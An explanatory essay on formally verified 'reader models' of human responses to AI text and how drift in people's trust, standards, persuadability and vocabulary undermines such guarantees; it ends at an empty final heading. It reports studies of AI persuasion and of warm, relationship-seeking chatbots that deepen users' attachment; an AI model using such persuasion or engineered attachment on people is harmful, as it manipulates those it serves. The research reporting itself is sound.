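# How long a model of human readers stays valid as people adapt to AI

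## What is a reader model, and what would verifying one guarantee?

A reader model is a learned simulator that predicts how people will respond to a piece of text. A reader here is anyone who receives text from an AI system and responds in belief, judgment or action. Such models matter to AI safety because some researchers want to prove, before an assistant sends a message, that the message will do no serious harm. Most of the harm a message can do depends on how its reader responds, so such a proof needs a mathematical description of people. Developers fit that description to past behavior, but people may respond differently as they get used to AI assistants. Work on this problem draws on formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems, and on the statistics of data that change over time.

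Suppose someone tells a health assistant that they have a headache and disturbed vision, which can be a sign of a stroke, and the assistant's draft reply attributes this to eye strain and recommends rest and water. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) measured how many people believed an almost identical reply. They showed 115 people, most of them in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 chatbot replies about five common complaints. The researchers classed five of the replies as wrong, though no clinician checked the labels. Of the 115 people, 41 agreed that the eye-strain advice was accurate, while only 13 agreed with a wrong reply about heartburn. These are opinions about hypothetical cases, and with so few people, the 36% for the eye-strain reply has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

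A reader model would spare the developer a new survey for every draft. Trained on many results of this kind, it might predict that 30% of readers would stay at home after the eye-strain draft. The assistant drops that draft and writes another, which tells the reader to see a doctor today, and now the model predicts 3%. If the rule is that at most 5% of readers may respond dangerously, the revised draft goes out. (The 30%, the 3% and the 5% are illustrative.)

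### The three parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the general form of this arrangement. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects the outside world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it does. In the health case, the reader model is part of the world model, the 5% rule is the specification, and the verifier is whatever program establishes that the predicted share stays under 5%. For one draft, the verifier could simply run the simulator over a large simulated population and calculate that share. For the assistant as a whole, the verifier has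 to cover every message the assistant might write, which is much harder.

The paper's appendix gives a formal version, in which a world model is a function that takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of an AI policy and a world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the number falls in a permitted range. The verifier works on the policy and the model, and the real world is not an input at any step.

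The framework has public funding through *Safeguarded AI*, a £59m programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which originally aimed to show that powerful AI could work behind a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA dropped the part of the programme that would have built the machine learning for this because frontier models were improving so fast that the needed capabilities would probably arrive anyway, the programme's then director explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judges timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before and puts cybersecurity first. The possible applications in that thesis range from microkernels to vaccine supply chains, but don't include checking an assistant's text against a model of its readers. Separately, LawZero has a formal safety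 case for a non-agentic AI that would watch other models and block them, according to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026).

### Why a rule about effects needs a model of people

A program can check some rules about text without a world model. For example, it can check a rule against naming any dose above the maximum on the label just by reading the text. Dalrymple and colleagues call this kind of rule a specification over input-output relations. The 5% rule is a specification over input-outcome relations because it concerns what happens after the message arrives, so the verifier needs a world model that connects messages to outcomes.

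Their example of a hard specification is almost the same case, a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends in complicated ways on many facts about the world, so a robust version of the rule would need a very detailed world model. One could instead require that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but that would require reliably extracting beliefs from a black box, which is also difficult.

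The paper's sketch of a medical system leaves out the reader. For an agent that diagnoses disease and gives medical advice, it proposes a world model consisting of the human body and environmental factors. With a perfect model of physiology, one could prove that the advice would help anyone who followed it, but patients might still misread it or not believe it. The sketch is only a few lines long, so it would be unfair to press this criticism too hard. Still, the paper's definition also requires the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification. If the specification is about what happens to patients, those effects include how patients interpret the advice and whether they believe it.

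*Directional AI Advice* (2026) suggests how indirect the effects of an AI's text can be. In its healthcare field experiment, patients with access to a chatbot said they were less likely to follow medical advice and found communication with their physicians less smooth. Diagnostic testing went up and prescribing went down. Over the following months, testing among the same patients was still 1.6 percentage points higher, but the fall in prescribing had faded. The chatbot's text affected testing by influencing patients, who then influenced their doctors. A description of the body would not have predicted this, and a rule about unnecessary tests would need a model of both patients and doctors.

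### What a reader model is made of

Developers can fit reader models to surveys, experiments, chat logs or preference votes. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) cites a language model that Suh and colleagues fine-tuned on survey data to predict how public opinion divides. Experiments come closer to what a verifier needs because the researcher controls the text and records the response. In the randomized trial reported in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), a single AI-written message raised people's stated intention to take a stool test by 0.60 standard deviations over no message, while expert-written materials raised it by 0.35. A model could learn from thousands of such pairs of text and response. Chat logs are plentiful, but they mostly record what people typed next and seldom what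 they did. Preference votes record which of two answers a person liked better, but people can like an answer that harms them.

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) introduces Chiron, a language model trained and evaluated on data from 78 social science experiments, with 288,307 person records and about 1.4 million individual decisions. In simulated experiments, Chiron's errors in estimating effect sizes were 82% to 94% lower than those of the comparison models.

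An easier method is to skip the fitting and prompt an ordinary language model to play a reader. *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) does this for patients leaving hospital. Its virtual patient is Meta's Llama 3.3 with a prompt that sets the patient's education, health literacy, personality and memory for their own medical history. An AI educator explains the discharge plan, and the virtual patient then answers questions about it. The best of eight educators reached a comprehension score of 0.72 out of 1. Two emergency physicians also talked with 48 of the virtual patients and rated how well they played their parts. These ratings check plausibility but do not establish that real patients would have retained the same things. Jang and colleagues say that the score is a proxy and that the benchmark is a screening step before tests with humans.

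Where do such models stand as material for a proof? Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would give if it worked. Level 0 is no world model. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, and a fine-tuned language model that predicts readers' responses belongs there, as does a prompted one. At level 2, machine learning produces causal models, and people can test whether it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the causal model. Level 4 requires a formal verification that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. (Level 5 does without a world model, by demanding that the specification hold in every possible world.)

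Engineers who design aircraft controllers can aim for the top of this scale because physics describes how aircraft behave, but nobody has a comparable theory of how people with headaches behave. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behavior can be both interpretable and highly accurate, and remark that such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence. They would accept weaker models for the social parts of a system than for its sensors, or a model that allows each person a set of possible behaviors. They rate verifiers on a separate scale from 0 to 10, and want at least level 8. A verifier near the top of its scale could therefore be using a reader model near the bottom of the other, and the guarantee would be no better than the reader model.

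The level also affects how long a guarantee stays valid. A level 4 model relies on regularities that persist as people get used to something, while a level 1 reader model relies on how particular people responded in a particular period. Denecke and Gabarron collected all their answers on August 30 and 31, 2025, and published them eleven months later.

### A valid proof about last year's readers

Suppose the verifier has proved that, according to the reader model, at most 3% of readers will stay at home after reading the revised draft. This result is about the model, so no later event can make it false. How many actual readers stay at home is an empirical question, so the model also has to be validated against human responses. This means showing the text to a new sample of people, recording what they do, and measuring how far the prediction was off.

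Suppose a validation in January finds the reader model exactly right. Over the year, people receive many AI replies that end with advice to see a doctor, and some start to skip that line the way they skip cookie notices. By December, 7% of readers stay home instead of going. Rerunning the verifier still gives the January result, because neither the text nor the reader model has changed. The proof is therefore still correct, even though the assistant now breaks the 5% rule.

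What happened between January and December is drift, a change over time in the distribution of readers' responses. To say how much drift there was, statisticians can use the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. For distributions P and Q over a finite list of outcomes,

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

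where the sum runs over the outcomes x. In the example there are two outcomes. Staying at home went from 0.03 to 0.07 and not staying at home from 0.97 to 0.93, so the distance is ½ (0.04 + 0.04) = 0.04. With only two outcomes it is simply the change in either probability.

A bound on total variation distance is useful to a verifier because it covers every event at once. If the distance between the model's predictions and readers' actual responses is at most 0.01, then a dangerous response proven to have at most a 3% probability under the model has at most a 4% probability in reality. The same one-point allowance applies to any other dangerous response the specification might name, and the verifier doesn't need to know in which direction people changed.

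The measure is crude, though, because it does not distinguish dangerous changes from harmless ones. If the responses are staying at home, phoning a doctor and going to hospital, and their shares move from 3%, 60% and 37% to 3%, 40% and 57%, the distance is 0.20. That is five times as large as before, even though the share in danger, those who stay at home, has not changed. In the first example the distance was only 0.04, but the number of people at risk more than doubled. A bound of 0.04 would be useless for a specification that tolerates one dangerous response in a thousand.

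A change in what readers see can look like a change in how they respond. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, 11% of respondents rated the wrong heartburn reply accurate, and 36% rated the wrong headache reply accurate. An assistant that sent the two replies equally often would mislead about 23.5% of its readers. If headache questions then became three times as common as heartburn questions, that share would rise to about 29.6%, even though readers were no more credulous than before. A developer can see this kind of change in the assistant's logs, and a guarantee that holds for each message separately still holds, provided the reader model is accurate for each message. A change in how readers respond to the same message doesn't show up in the text, and it directly undermines the guarantee for that message.

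The same confusion can arise between studies. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, found that lay participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers, and reported a strong tendency to follow them. In the survey by Denecke and Gabarron, trust in inaccurate replies was about two points lower, on a seven-point scale, than trust in accurate ones. We can't tell from these two studies whether people have become more critical, because the inaccurate answers were of different kinds. Those in the Shekar study were answers to real patients' questions, and a panel of four physicians had mostly marked them as doubtful or wrong. Denecke and Gabarron had an AI write wrong answers on purpose, and some were blatantly wrong, such as the claim that heartburn is never dangerous. Measuring drift requires showing the same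 texts to new people.

### The warning about drivers

Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the problem with cars. If an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without its test driver stepping in, one may conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles, as long as it stays in the same operating domain. But human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around such vehicles as they get used to them, and then the assessment might cease to hold even though the vehicle hasn't changed. In a footnote, they add that the use of powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, so one should assume that distributional shift will occur, meaning that the data a system meets will differ from the data it was tested on.

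They raise all this as an objection to safety testing and as a reason to prefer guarantees based on a world model. That seems right for a world model made of physics, but it is much less convincing for a level 1 reader model, because the only evidence for such a model is a test against human responses. The reader model now relies on the same assumption that the assistant did, that people will go on behaving as they have.

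They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a real advantage for reader models, because a developer who has written down that 3% of readers will ignore a line of advice knows what to measure next year. They also argue that if AI systems become able to carry out complicated plans reliably, which is what would make them dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This second argument helps less, because a very accurate model of this year's readers can be wrong about next year's unless it also models how readers change.

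The paper suggests monitoring the system in use for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and deploying the system only for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. For a reader model, renewal would have to include new human responses, because verifying the same assistant against the same reader model would only reproduce the old certificate. The paper does not specify the length of the period. When the world model includes human readers, the length depends on how quickly their responses to the same text change.

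## Do people judge the same AI text differently as they get used to it?

To measure how fast readers change, researchers have to keep the AI the same, and companies rarely do. Users have complained that almost every popular assistant "got dumber" at some point. Some of these complaints had a basis, since the model behind ChatGPT behaved differently on several tasks in June 2023 than in March. But people would make the same complaint about an unchanged assistant if they had come to expect more of it. A few studies can separate these explanations because they held the model constant while people kept using AI.

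### Fifteen months of votes on unchanged models

The largest of these studies uses Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't affect the verdict. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Many of the models on the site in those months were fixed, either because they were dated snapshots that the vendor offers as unchanging, such as OpenAI's gpt-4-0314, or because their weights had been published. Chen and colleagues excluded 23 names that could point to a changing model, which left 1,260,967 votes on pairs of fixed models.

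They then compared each pair only with itself, using the regression

BothBad = α_p + β · months + error,

where BothBad is 1 if the voter rejects both answers and 0 otherwise. The constant α_p is different for each pair p and absorbs how good its two models are. The slope β therefore depends only on how verdicts on the same two models changed over time, and it would be about zero if neither the voters nor their prompts had changed. It came out at 1.71 percentage points a month, on an average of 17.1%. Ties hardly moved, so the total variation distance between one month's votes and the next month's was also roughly 0.017.

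Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to show the change without a regression. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in every pair, and overall it went from 15.5% to 23.3%. The later votes came an average of 5.3 months after the earlier ones. A reader model that fitted the earlier votes perfectly would have underestimated the later share by almost eight points. Most pairs have votes from a much shorter period, and the fifteen-month trend is pieced together from pairs whose voting periods overlap. Among the few pairs with at least six months of votes, which were mostly older open models, the share rose by 1.10 points a month. If either rate held for a year, the share would rise by about 13 to 21 points.

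Voters typed new prompts each time, so the texts they judged in Arena changed even though the models stayed the same. If people had started asking harder questions, the same models would have given worse answers. Chen and colleagues controlled for the prompt's language, length and difficulty, among other things, and the slope fell only to 1.57. For easy English prompts with no follow-up questions, it was 1.30. But all these controls together explain only about 2% of the variation in votes within a pair, so changes in prompts could still explain more of the trend than these results suggest. Under a standard assumption about how measured and unmeasured features of prompts are related, the trend would vanish only if a complete list of features explained about 23% of that variation.

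The researchers also tested whether vendors had quietly changed how they served the models, and whether website redesigns had changed how people voted. Across 28 versions of the analysis, the slope was always positive but ranged from 0.97 to 2.61, so the direction of the drift is much more certain than its speed.

On Arena, "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. The models improved so much over that period that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against an average one from May 2023. Voters had also become harsher, but the overall share doesn't show this because the better answers almost canceled it out.

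### Why the ranking held

Chen and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of a vote. The voter perceives the two answers as having qualities q_a and q_b, and has a threshold r that an answer must reach to be acceptable. The voter rejects both answers if both qualities are below r, and otherwise picks the better one. If the qualities are 6 and 4 and the threshold is 5, the first answer wins. If the threshold rises to 7, the vote becomes "both are bad", although the voter would still say the first answer is better. The voter needs a standard from memory, which can shift, to judge whether an answer is good enough, but not to choose between two answers on the same screen.

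The votes mostly fit this account. Almost all of the extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one answer or the other. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Over seven months, the confidence interval allows a total change of at most 1.9 points in either direction, even though rejections of both answers became about 14 points more common.

This stability does not follow from the simple model alone. A higher threshold leaves fewer comparisons with a winner, and if the stronger model would have won most of those removed, its share of the rest would fall. Something like this may have happened early on. During 2023 the stronger model's share dropped as much as 9.4 points below its level in May, when there were few votes and few models, and from December it stayed 4 to 6 points below. So the ranking held for eight months, but it had moved before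 that.

### Were the voters the same people?

The average could also have risen because fussier people joined the site (composition change). To test this, Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters who were active for at least a month and compared each voter's later votes with their earlier ones. Rejections rose by 1.90 points a month among these voters. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, rejections rose by 2.30 points a month, though this estimate is based on only 1,292 voters.

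A "voter" here is an identifier derived from an internet address, which may represent a household, an office or a whole university. If new, harsher people voted from an old address, they would look like one person becoming harsher. If that were the main cause, we would expect a smaller slope within addresses than overall, because many addresses belong to a single person, whose judgments would not have changed under this explanation. The slope within addresses was slightly larger, so individuals probably did change, but this result doesn't show by how much.

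Later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones. On their first recorded vote, people who arrived in August 2024 were 11.6 percentage points more likely to reject both answers from the same pair than people who arrived in May 2023. They may have brought higher standards from using AI elsewhere. Some were probably returning voters on a new connection, in which case the figure partly measures the change within individuals again.

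Nobody recorded how much AI these people had used, so the link to exposure is an inference. The average quality of the models on Arena rose almost linearly over time, and anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the data equally well. One test measures the effect of exposure more directly. Arena chooses which models a visitor sees, so whether someone has just seen a strong one is largely chance, and seeing one did not make their next judgment harsher. If better AI raises people's standards, it seems to do so slowly.

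The votes also can't show whether people's standards rose or they got better at noticing errors. Someone who has learned to spot invented references will reject an answer they would once have accepted, even if their standards haven't changed. The difference matters for safety because readers become harder to mislead when they notice more errors, but not when they merely expect better writing.

### Four weeks with one model

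Arena's voters chose when to come and what to ask. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, controlled both the AI and the amount of contact. They made five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B using a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations that researchers can add or subtract. Adding it made the model friendly, humorous and inclined to talk about itself, which the researchers call relationship-seeking. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. Of the 2,028 British adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation. Each was randomly assigned one version to talk with for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or British policy, and rated it after each conversation.

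In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Familiarity therefore had opposite effects on the two kinds of text, and an average over both would have shown almost no drift. Applying the same correction for familiarity to both would make the predictions worse for one of them.

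People rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful, and the difference between them showed no clear change over the month. Helpfulness ratings did change by topic, though. Ratings for conversations about personal matters fell by 0.28 points per session relative to those about policy, or more than five points over the trial.

Each Friday, participants also rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished, which the researchers call separation distress. It rose by 1.92 points a week across all versions, and faster for the warmer ones, even as people felt less understood by the AI. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it may be a reaction to the end of the study and might not continue with further use. About 23% of participants liked the AI less over time but became sadder to stop, while for 45% both liking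 and sadness rose.

A separate group of 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session, then no further contact until a follow-up about a month later. Comparing them with the four-week group can show which effects need repetition. At the end of either study, participants learned that the servers would shut down and could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. After four weeks, 44% did so, and the odds were twice as high as after one session. The model's warmth affected goodbyes only in the four-week group. Compared with a cold version, four weeks with a warm one also raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship by 5.8 points and their belief that AI is actually conscious by 4.9 points. After a single session, the corresponding effects were 1.3 and 0.9 points, neither statistically distinguishable from zero.

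Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two groups, so they don't treat differences between them as causal. The four-week group also answered the questions about companionship and consciousness right after their last conversation, while the single-session group answered them a month after their only one. A single session might have had an effect that wore off before anyone measured it. The goodbyes don't have this timing problem, because both groups made that choice at the end of a session.

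If a simulator predicted first sessions perfectly, a developer who used it to choose a version for daily use would expect warmth to raise engagement by 11 points, but the actual gain would be about 4. The simulator would be roughly right about helpfulness. It would also predict that warmth makes no difference to whether people say goodbye, which was true after one session but false after twenty. More first-session data would not fix these errors. The simulator would need the reader's past exposure as an input, and training data from people with different amounts of exposure.

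### Fading persuasion and growing resistance

For a safety guarantee, what an AI can persuade people of matters more than how engaging they find it. Several teams have used a chatbot to persuade people, then asked the same people again later. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued with British adults about political issues. A month later, 36% of the immediate effect remained for the first chat and 42% for the second.

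In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters, and asked 2,782 of the participants to rate the same policies again five to ten months later. Among these people, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a related experiment, the AI raised donations to a charity, but that effect was no longer detectable four and a half months later. The team preregistered the original experiments but not the follow-up.

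Results may differ for other topics and arguments. Sheen (2025) used a GPT-3.5 chatbot to argue about legal kidney markets and free trade. After seven weeks, only the arguments told as stories still had an effect, but the combined sample still showed some change at eighteen weeks. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports effects that grew stronger over two weeks. In that experiment, the chatbot pushed low ratings up and high ratings down. Ratings near the ends of a scale tend to move toward the middle anyway when people answer again, so a result like this depends heavily on the comparison with people nobody tried to persuade.

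The fading of a conversation's effect over time doesn't show that people are becoming harder to persuade. That would mean a later conversation moves the same person less than an earlier one did. Suppose a chatbot moves someone by 13 points in January, and only 2 points of that shift remain by October. If they then discuss a new issue with it, they might move by 5, 13 or 18 points, and the January effect could have faded identically in each case. If they move by 13 again, a reader model that predicts what people think right after a message needs no correction, however much of the January effect has worn off.

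Fading does matter if the safety rule is about lasting beliefs. A model fitted to answers people gave minutes after the conversation would overstate the 2026 follow-up result almost sevenfold. But that error comes from using the model to predict later beliefs when it was fitted to immediate ones, and it would exist even if readers never adapted to AI.

A direct test of resistance would randomly assign people to different numbers of persuasive conversations and then give everyone the same new one. There seems to be no published result from such an experiment with AI, although some datasets come close. In the 2026 study, many participants had several conversations on different issues, and the main statistical model includes a count of each person's earlier ones. But the count does not interact with the treatment, so the estimated persuasive effect of AI is constrained to be the same in a person's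 fifth conversation as in their first. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the questions for future work. Kirk and colleagues also included weekly persuasion tasks in their trial, in which participants discussed moral dilemmas or giving part of a £5 bonus to charity, but left those results for a separate paper.

The dataset closest to this question is *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), in which 770 Italian adults each talked with one of four language models once a week for four weeks. Each person kept the same model and topic (climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation). After ten turns, they rated how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion, and said how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep rather than donate to a related cause. Carrillo and colleagues published all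 the answers but did not report how the answers changed from week to week.

Even a clear decline over the four weeks would be hard to interpret. People who changed their minds in the first week would have less room to change later, and people who had heard the same arguments three times may have been bored. The study had no control group that talked to the AI only in the fourth week. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 completed all four conversations, and they may have been unusually patient or fond of chatbots. The free-text answers also need care, because one of the two sample records in the paper, supposedly a participant's current thoughts on climate change, reads like an encyclopedia entry with bullet points.

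Experiments with warnings show that readers can resist AI persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot was there to persuade them reduced its effect by 6.8 points and led them to argue back more. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a benefit from a general warning before the conversation. Shoppers were harder to protect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 55.5% of people still chose a sponsored product when sponsored products were labeled and they were told that the chatbot would promote some products. That was 5.7 points fewer than without the warning, a difference that could be due to chance.

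These participants received the warning just before the test. Over years of ordinary use, people might develop the same suspicion, or they might become comfortable enough to stop looking for a motive. Repetition could also make persuasion more effective. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) points out that a few interactions are unlikely to change a strongly held view, and that researchers may need to follow people over many conversations to see whether AI can change one. A reader model fitted to single conversations could therefore overestimate or underestimate how persuasive someone would find AI in their fiftieth conversation.

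### Which responses moved and which held

Judgments against a remembered standard, such as whether an answer is good enough, changed most clearly, along with reactions that depend on novelty. People became less engaged with warm AI, and the lift in mood it gave them shrank by 0.12 points per session. Choices between two answers on the same screen stayed stable in 2024, as did the helpfulness of warm AI relative to cold AI. People's sense of whether their AI was more like a tool or a friend also showed no significant trend after the first weekly measurement. Attachment was the main response that grew. There is no usable estimate of how fast resistance to persuasion rises or falls.

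This affects what a developer can use an old reader model for. In the stroke example, a model trained on last year's votes might still identify which of two drafts people prefer. But checking the rule that at most 5% of readers may respond dangerously requires an absolute share, and in the fourteen long-running Arena pairs, the share of rejections rose by half in about five months. Harsher readers are not necessarily safer, because someone who has become quicker to dismiss an AI's answers may dismiss the advice to see a doctor today as readily as the eye-strain advice.

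## How do trust, reliance and norms about AI text move over time?

Voters on Chatbot Arena became harsher toward unchanged models month by month. Extending that trend may not predict how wrong a reader model will be next year, because some other adaptations to AI later reversed, and others stopped after an initial jump. The best-documented reversal concerns a single word.

### The rise and fall of "delve"

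Early versions of ChatGPT overused "delve". When GPT-3.5 revised scientific abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained the word rose about 380-fold. People who wrote "delve" in 2023 may have pasted it from a chatbot, so Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for it in speech. The latest version of their study covers English-language podcasts from 2017 to April 2026. They used a classifier to remove scripted talk, which left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of conversation.

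ChatGPT reached the whole English-speaking world at about the same time, so there is no untouched population to compare podcasters with. The synthetic control method builds a comparison out of other words instead. Let y_t be the logarithm of the share of episodes that contain "delve" in month t. The researchers picked 100 "donor" words whose use had followed a similar course over the six years before ChatGPT's release. They gave each donor j a weight w_j, with no negative weights and a total of one, so that the weighted average tracked "delve" as closely as possible in those six years. After the release, the same weighted average estimates what would have happened to "delve" without ChatGPT, and the effect is the gap between the two:

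gap_t = y_t − Σ w_j · y_{j,t}.

If the donor words predict that 1% of episodes would have contained the word and 1.44% did, the effect is 44%. This only works if ChatGPT did not change how often people used the donor words. The researchers excluded words that ChatGPT clearly overused or underused, along with the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", because people who say "delve" more often may say "explore" less. They then ran the same procedure on each of the 100 donor words as if it were the word of interest, and none departed from its predicted use as sharply as "delve" did.

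Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, use of "delve" in science and technology podcasts was about 44% above its expected level (confidence interval 22% to 63%). In education and business podcasts it was a little over 30% above, and in sports podcasts it had not risen. The excess peaked around mid-2024 and then disappeared. In the last six months of data, use in science and technology podcasts was about 15% below the expected level. Extrapolating in a straight line from the release through the 44% figure would have given an excess of roughly 110% for those months.

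In a general sample of podcasts, "delve" rose by only 9% and then fell to 35% below its expected level. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which ChatGPT had also overused, rose and stayed up. Knowing that people had started to pick up a word from ChatGPT was therefore not enough to predict whether they would keep using it.

A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), compared 22.1 million words of podcast conversation from before and after 2022. It also found that AI-associated words became moderately more common overall, while their synonyms barely changed. "Delve" rose 47%, but it occurred only a few dozen times in each period, so the increase could be due to chance. The study pooled the years from 2023 to 2025, which would have hidden any reversal during that period.

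We can't tell from the podcasts whether speakers got their words from a chatbot or from one another. To test whether people pick up words directly from a chatbot, Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with one they had secretly instructed to use only one of two synonyms, such as "mug" and never "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud for a future human player. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. The synonym each person encountered was randomly assigned, so the chatbot caused the difference. Only 15 people had noticed the pattern in its vocabulary. However, the test came minutes after the game, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted until the next day.

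### Why did the word fall?

In the spring of 2024, researchers published lists of words typical of ChatGPT, and "delve" became widely known as a sign of AI. In May, OpenAI made GPT-4o available for free, and that model overused the word much less than GPT-3.5 had. The use of "delve" in speech fell around the same time, so the podcast data can't separate the effects of these two changes. Yakura and colleagues think that people avoiding the word and changes to the models both played a part.

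Researchers disagree about why "delve" became less common in scientific writing. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in nearly 1.3 million preprint abstracts and found that "delve" began to decline in April 2024. Leiter and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that GPT-4o was the likely cause of such a decline. But GPT-4o came out in May and would have taken time to affect abstracts, so Geng and Trotta instead attribute the decline to writers' awareness that "delve" is associated with AI. They also point out that the use of "significant", which ChatGPT uses often but hardly anyone recognizes as an AI word, kept rising.

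*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 14,262 papers from the main conference on human-computer interaction. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" was also a well-known sign of AI, but it rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23 over the same years. This difference is hard to explain by awareness alone, because authors avoiding every word with a bad reputation should have used "underscore" less too. The word became less common in science and technology podcasts after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that much of its rise in papers came from software rather than the authors' own vocabulary.

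Neither explanation accounts for everything. If people had only stopped seeing "delve" in chatbot answers, they might be expected to return to their old usage, but podcasters ended up using it less than they did before chatbots. That looks like avoidance, although people may also have copied GPT-5, which uses the word less than human writers do. The cause matters for forecasting because a developer can anticipate a new model but may have little warning before a word acquires a bad reputation, which can happen in a few weeks.

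None of these studies measured how people respond when they hear or read "delve", which is what a reader model would have to predict. But someone who avoids the word because it sounds like AI probably reacts differently to a message containing it than they would have in 2022, and a reader model fitted that year would have no data on the new reaction.

### Trust after a lecture and after ten days

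Trust can change much faster than vocabulary. Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, studied 71 students in an advanced software engineering course at the University of California, San Diego. In one lecture, the students learned about GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, and tried it on a small task. Afterwards, 49.3% said their trust in it had risen and 16.9% said it had fallen. They then spent ten days using it to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines. After that, 39.4% reported a rise and 36.6% a fall. Of the 35 students whose trust had risen after the lecture, 14 now said it had fallen.

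The share reporting a fall in trust had more than doubled, but slightly more students still reported a rise. Average agreement with the statement "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose slightly, from 2.96 before the lecture to 3.15 after the project on a five-point scale, though neither of the two steps in that rise was clearly more than chance. Within the class, students' trust was diverging. Many whose trust rose had seen Copilot write correct code, while many of the others had watched it fail to find the right file or fix its own mistakes.

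This study is too small and too local to give a rate for anyone else. The declines were measured in 12 students the first time and 26 the second, all in one course and with no comparison group. The lecturer had also deliberately shown them Copilot's errors.

Other studies found only rising trust. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), 302 people wrote with a language model. Their trust in it rose by 0.111 points per turn on a seven-point scale, while their confidence in their own ability fell. Most of the increase in trust came from people who started with little. At that rate, someone in the middle of the scale would reach the top after 27 turns, so the rise has to level off or reverse.

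Trust can also rise across repeated sessions. Participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) found a chatbot more competent and useful from one session to the next, whether or not it was personalized. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study in which logistics experts came to trust an AI more over time even though they recognized its imperfections. The San Diego students had to produce a working feature with their AI, which may have made its failures harder to overlook.

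### Relying on AI without trusting it

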